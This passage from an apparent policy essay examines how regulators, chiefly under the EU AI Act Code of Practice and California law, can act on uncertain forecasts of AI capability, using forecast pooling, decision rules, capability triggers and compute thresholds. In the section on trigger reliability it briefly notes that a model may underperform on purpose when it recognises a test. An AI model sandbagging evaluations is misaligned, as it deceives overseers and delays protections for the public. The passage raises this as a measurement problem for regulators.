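A developer could also label material dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. The public would be better protected if auditors who had seen the restricted material stated whether it changed the result. Those auditors need to be independent, and Jackson and colleagues say no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it. They suggest drawing auditors from a pool, possibly at random, so developers can't choose lenient ones.

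Developers may still hide a risk if they fear being sued for revealing it before they have a remedy. Jackson and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", which would protect those who report risks in good faith. They also cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral third party because companies hesitated to give safety data directly to regulators. A safe harbour would probably lead developers to report more risks, but it should protect only the reporting. If it also excused a developer from fixing the problem, a company could escape responsibility for a known danger by filing a report about it.

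## How regulators can act on an uncertain forecast

A regulator who has checked a forecast as far as possible still has to decide what to do with it. Regulators in the European Union now face this problem routinely, because developers' forecasts are part of how the EU supervises AI. The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers who sign the voluntary code can show that they comply with the Act by following it. Other developers have to prove compliance another way.

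### The EU's forecasting duty

Developers who follow the Code's safety chapter write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework defines systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk that require specific safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, includes a tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches that tier if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must have strong protection against theft before it develops such a model, and must check customers' identities before it gives them access to the advanced hacking capabilities.

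Under Measure 1.1, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires developers to estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their current AI models has reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" and "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". Developers must support their estimates with "justifications, including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

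This wording usefully requires a developer to forecast when it will have the AI model, even if it plans to keep the model for internal use. It also requires a dated changelog, with reasons, for each update to the framework, so officials can see whether a forecast moved and why.

But "reasonably foresee" doesn't specify a probability. Under the invented forecast, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2045, a developer could report 2027, when the chance reaches 10%, or 2030, when it reaches 50%, and defend either as reasonable. Ranges are optional, so a developer could apparently comply by giving a single year and a paragraph of justification. Each developer also defines its own tiers, so two companies that both expect to reach "tier 3" in 2028 may be forecasting different events.

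Forecasts can also go out of date between reviews, which may be up to 12 months apart. Developers must reassess the framework sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, receives the unredacted framework, but the public usually sees less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the public summary of the company's EU framework and also serves as its framework under California law.

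The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of AI models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter whose signatories, including several civil society groups, ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. With that capacity, officials could check the measurements a forecast starts from, even though they can't verify the forecast itself when they receive it.

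### Combining several developers' forecasts

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the developers who signed the Code. In March 2026 the taskforce met to discuss combining the developers' forecasts. The July meeting dealt with other matters, such as monitoring AI models after release, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) does not mention forecasts.

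Combining the forecasts is difficult because a regulator could use them to answer several different questions. Suppose three developers define a particular tier the same way and put their own chances of crossing it within a year at 90%, 50% and 10%. The average, 50%, is the chance that a developer picked at random will cross, which few regulators need to know.

If three developers have 90%, 50% and 10% chances of crossing a threshold, the chance that at least one crosses depends on how their outcomes are related. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none crosses is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 4.5%, so the chance that at least one does is 95.5%. If the outcomes are fully linked, a developer crosses only when every developer with a higher chance also does, so the chance that at least one crosses is 90%.

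| What the regulator needs to decide | Useful summary | Fully linked | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to prepare for the capability at all | Chance that at least one crosses | 90% | 95.5% |
| How many inspectors to hire | Average number that cross | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Whether most of the industry will need the safeguard | Chance that at least two cross | 50% | 50% |
| Whether the tier will still separate developers | Chance that all three cross | 10% | 4.5% |

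In this example, the link between outcomes hardly affects the first answer, because one developer is already almost certain to cross. The link matters far more when no developer is close to certain. If ten developers each forecast a 10% chance of crossing, the chance that at least one crosses is 10% if their outcomes are fully linked and 65% if they are independent. The true figure is probably in between, because developers buy similar chips and read the same research but make separate bets on training methods.

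Under Measure 1.1, each developer forecasts its own AI models, so the three numbers describe three different events. Averaging them would make sense if all three developers were forecasting the same event, such as the first crossing by anyone, because the numbers would then be estimates of one probability.

The same distinction applies to dates. If three developers each see an even chance of crossing by the end of 2028, the average of their median dates is the end of 2028. But if their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one will have crossed by then is 87.5%. A regulator who used the average date to prepare for the first crossing would probably be too late.

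Developers could also deprive the AI Office of information by pooling their forecasts before they file them. If all three filed the shared average instead of their own estimates, the AI Office would receive 50% three times and would not learn that one company is almost sure it will cross the threshold. It would be better for each developer to file its own estimate confidentially and for the AI Office to combine them.

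Even then, the total would leave out some developers. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A government preparing for attacks needs the probability for "at least one developer", which could be higher than the probability for "at least one signatory".

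### Why a developer might report an early or late date

A developer that expects to cross a tier soon has reasons to report a later date. An early date raises questions about why the safeguards are not ready, and it could become evidence in a lawsuit if something goes wrong. Developers can also have reasons to report an earlier date. A company raising money may want investors to think powerful AI is close, and a cautious company may report an early date because nobody will blame it for being ready too soon.

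In theory, a regulator could encourage honest forecasts by charging developers a fee based on their Brier scores. A developer gets the best expected Brier score by reporting what it believes. If it believes the probability is 60% but reports 20%, its expected score worsens by 0.4², or 0.16. Suppose the fee were the score multiplied by a fixed sum, and reporting 20% let the developer put off €10 million of security work. The fixed sum would have to exceed €62.5 million for honest reporting to be cheaper. The Code has no such fee, and it would be hard to defend charging a developer so much for an honest forecast that turned out wrong.

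The developer also influences the outcome used to score its forecast. It runs most of the tests that show whether an AI model has reached a tier, so a company that forecast 2029 could avoid finding that a model had reached the tier in 2028 by testing late or badly. METR's template limits this freedom by setting test points in advance, including one at each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). Outside testers would limit it further.

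Regulators can make their rules depend less on the forecast. If a safeguard becomes compulsory when tests show a capability, regardless of when the developer predicted it would appear, the developer gains little by giving a late date. Officials can still use the date to plan their own work. They could also ask developers for short-term predictions, such as the next AI model's score on a named test, and learn within months whether a developer tends to predict progress too early or too late.

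### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The COVID-19 forecasts helped to change the behaviour they assumed. AI forecasts can do this too, which can make them less or more accurate. A forecast that AI will soon help criminals break into hospitals may lead hospitals to improve their defences, so that the attacks fail. A forecast that some capability will arrive in 2028 may encourage companies and investors to aim for 2028. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers later planned their research around that pace, so the prediction was accurate partly because they worked to meet it.

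A combined forecast could have the same effect on AI developers. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which CADE describes as covering cases where a developer considers advancing its AI models because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office told the taskforce in July that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. If the AI Office published a 95.5% chance that some developer will cross a tier within a year, each developer could argue that its own restraint would make little difference. This is a reason to publish such a figure carefully, and perhaps not to name the developers closest to crossing.

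Sometimes no forecast can stay accurate once it is published. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious incident is 30% without a safeguard and 10% with it, and a law requires the safeguard whenever the official forecast is above 20%. Any forecast above 20% brings the safeguard into force and lowers the chance to 10%, while any forecast of 20% or less leaves the chance at 30%. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast can exist if people's response changes smoothly with the number, but a legal cutoff makes the response jump.

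The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving a conditional forecast, such as 30% without the safeguard and 10% with it. Both numbers remain valid whatever the government does. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

### Four ways to choose when to require a safeguard

Regulators face deep uncertainty when the parties can't agree on the forecast model or the probabilities to put into it. Common decision methods handle this uncertainty differently, and a single hypothetical choice can show where they lead to different decisions.

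Suppose a regulator is deciding when to require better protection against the theft of AI models. The protection takes a year to build and costs the industry €100 million a year from the date of the order. Once AI models reach the eight-hour hacking tier in METR's template, each year without protection causes an expected loss of €200 million, all of which the protection would prevent. The best AI models now manage 30-minute challenges, so the length of challenge they can manage must double four times to reach that tier.

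There are three possible futures. Time horizons double every three months in the fast one, every six months in the middle one and every 18 months in the slow one, so AI models reach the tier after one, two or six years respectively. The regulator can require the protection now, on a fixed date one year from now, after a trigger, or never. The trigger is a test result showing that an AI model can solve two-hour challenges.

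The table gives the total cost of protection and losses over six years, in millions of euros. The weighted average uses probabilities of 10% for the fast future, 30% for the middle one and 60% for the slow one.

| Option | Fast | Middle | Slow | Weighted average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require it now | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Require it in one year | 700 | 500 | 500 | 520 | 700 | 500 |
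| Wait for the trigger | 650 | 500 | 300 | 395 | 650 | 300 |
| Never require it | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 340 | 1,000 | 400 |

Someone who goes by expected value picks the option with the lowest weighted average, which here means never requiring the protection. This method uses all the information in the forecast, but its answer is reliable only if the probabilities are. The answer also depends on the six-year limit, because losses in the slow future would begin just as the six years end and so would not be counted.

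A regulator who takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome would require the protection now. Samwald and colleagues include the precautionary principle in the Code, particularly for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the data. They don't define it as avoiding the worst case, and they draw the milder conclusion that developers should extrapolate current trends when they look for risks. The strict version ignores how likely each future is. In the slow future, it costs the industry €600 million for protection against a threat that has not arrived. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strict precautionary principle can rule out every option, because safeguards carry risks of their own.

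Robust decision making is a method for finding an option that does tolerably well across many possible futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test each option against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then improve the option or show decision-makers the trade-offs.

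One common measure of robustness is regret, the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same future. Waiting for the trigger costs €50 million more than the best option in the fast future and €300 million more in the slow future. Its maximum regret is therefore €300 million, the smallest of any option in the table, so by this measure the regulator should wait for the trigger.

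The analysis also shows which disagreements about the forecast matter. With the chance of the fast future held at 10%, never requiring the protection has a lower average cost than the trigger only if the slow future is more than about 51% likely. Requiring it now beats the trigger on average only if the fast future is at least two thirds likely. The regulator therefore needs to judge whether slow progress is more likely than not, but doesn't need an exact distribution. If it can't tell whether the chance of slow progress is 50% or 60%, it has good reason to choose the trigger.

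These results depend on the harm estimate. If the yearly loss were €2 billion instead of €200 million, the trigger would have the lowest average cost, at €485 million. But its regret in the fast future would rise to €950 million, so requiring the protection now would have the smallest maximum regret. A tenfold error is modest for a harm estimate, since the top of the published interval for ransomware losses was 200 times the bottom. In this example, the size of the loss deserves as much attention as the date.

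### Setting a trigger early enough

A trigger is useful only if it leaves time to act. In the fast future above, the trigger comes six months before the tier, but the protection takes a year to build. The warning level should be

warning level = tier / 2^(time needed / doubling time)

For an eight-hour tier whose protection takes a year to build, the warning level is about two hours and 25 minutes if horizons double every seven months, and 48 minutes if they double every 3.6 months. A regulator who set the level for the slower pace would have about six months' notice instead of twelve if horizons grew at the faster one.

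Triggers therefore reduce the need for forecasts but do not remove it. The regulator still has to know how fast AI models could improve during the time it takes to build the safeguard, but not the year in which they will reach the tier. Forecasters can test their predictions over a period that short. A cautious regulator would assume the fastest plausible pace and accept that it will sometimes order the safeguard earlier than necessary.

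British flood planners use a similar approach. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan protects London against a rise in sea level that nobody can predict exactly. The agency monitors indicators such as the measured sea level, and brings decisions forward or delays them as the indicators change. In 2023 it brought the deadline for raising some of the upriver defences forward by 15 years, to 2050. However, flood planners have decades to respond, and they can measure the water level without relying on anyone who has a reason to hide it.

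AI tests are less dependable. Testers may fail to draw out everything an AI model can do, or the model may do worse than it could because it recognises the test. Both errors delay the trigger. If the tests missed the warning level, the cost in the example would be €1 billion in the fast future, the same as with no requirement. Measurement error causes similar trouble, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Regulators who write "two hours" into a rule also have to specify whether this means the central estimate or the top of the interval.

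The Code already uses trigger points, though mainly to decide when to test. Developers choose when to run lighter checks between full assessments, and Samwald and colleagues suggest basing these on time, training compute, development stage or the number of users. A regulator could add a fixed date after which the safeguard is compulsory unless the developer shows that its AI models are still well below the warning level. A missed test result would then delay protection only until that date. The developer would also have a reason to test properly, since it would need good results to avoid having to adopt the safeguard.

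### Fixed thresholds

Laws more often use thresholds that anyone can calculate. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. This duty also requires a forecast, but an easy one, because companies reserve the computing power for a large training run well in advance.

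The threshold is less reliable as a measure of danger. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the Code covered every leading AI model when it appeared, and that the threshold may evolve. Since then, a fixed threshold has become easier to pass each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 AI models (90% interval) will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. An office that assigned two officials to each model would need between 206 and 612 people.

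Developers need less computing power each year to reach the same performance. The threshold can therefore cover many AI models that have become ordinary and miss efficient ones that are as capable as the models it was meant to catch.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any AI model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year, which is far easier to plan for. But older models would escape scrutiny as newer ones grew larger, even though the older ones would be no less dangerous than before. A moving threshold is therefore more useful to a regulator who wants to monitor new capabilities as they appear than to one who wants to control a capability that is already common.

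The AI Act partly allows for errors in its threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can designate an AI model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model has none. This makes the threshold a quick first filter that doesn't have to be very accurate.

California's thresholds for regulating AI use both computing power and harm. A law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as those involving help with biological weapons or cyberattacks that an AI model carries out without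 meaningful human oversight.

The "single incident" condition excludes some very large harms. A thousand separate ransomware attacks that each cost $2 million would cause $2 billion in losses without meeting the definition. The definition also sets no minimum probability, so developers have to decide for themselves which risks are "material", and they may disagree about whether a 1% chance per year counts.

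### When an estimate falls near the line

A forecast's median can fall below a regulatory threshold while its average falls above it. Suppose a modeller's median estimate is that a certain kind of AI-assisted attack would injure or kill 25 people, with a 90% interval from 2.5 to 250. If the probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, the average is about 67 people, because the rare large attacks raise it, and the chance of more than 50 is 31%. A developer that could choose between the median and the average could therefore choose whether its forecast exceeds California's threshold of 50.

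A regulator can settle this by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let M be the cost of wrongly treating a case as below the line, and C the cost of wrongly treating it as above. The regulator should then treat it as above the line whenever the probability that it really is above exceeds

C / (C + M)

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 10%, and the attack with a 31% chance is above it. The cutoff rises to 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, which puts the attack below it.

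The cutoff should therefore depend on the consequences of being above it. A duty to run more tests or file a report is a small burden, so a fairly small chance that a model is over the threshold should be enough. Blocking a model's release is a much larger burden on its developer and users, so the regulator should require a higher probability unless the possible harm is also much greater. One law could reasonably use both cutoffs for the same threshold.

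The same rule can apply to computing power. Suppose the extra duties apply when there is at least a 10% chance that a developer's training compute is over 10²⁵ operations. If the developer's estimate has a typical error of 20%, it would avoid the duties only if its central estimate was below about 7.7 × 10²⁴. With a typical error of 50%, the limit would fall to about 5.3 × 10²⁴. Developers would therefore benefit from measuring more carefully, whereas a rule based only on the central estimate would give them no reason to.

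Under this rule, however, a developer can also gain by claiming more precision than it has. Officials can check claims about computing power against records of chips and hours. They have less evidence about capabilities and harms, so they would need to compare the developer's past forecast intervals with what its AI models later did. A developer whose 90% intervals had missed the outcome four times out of ten would have to use wider ones.
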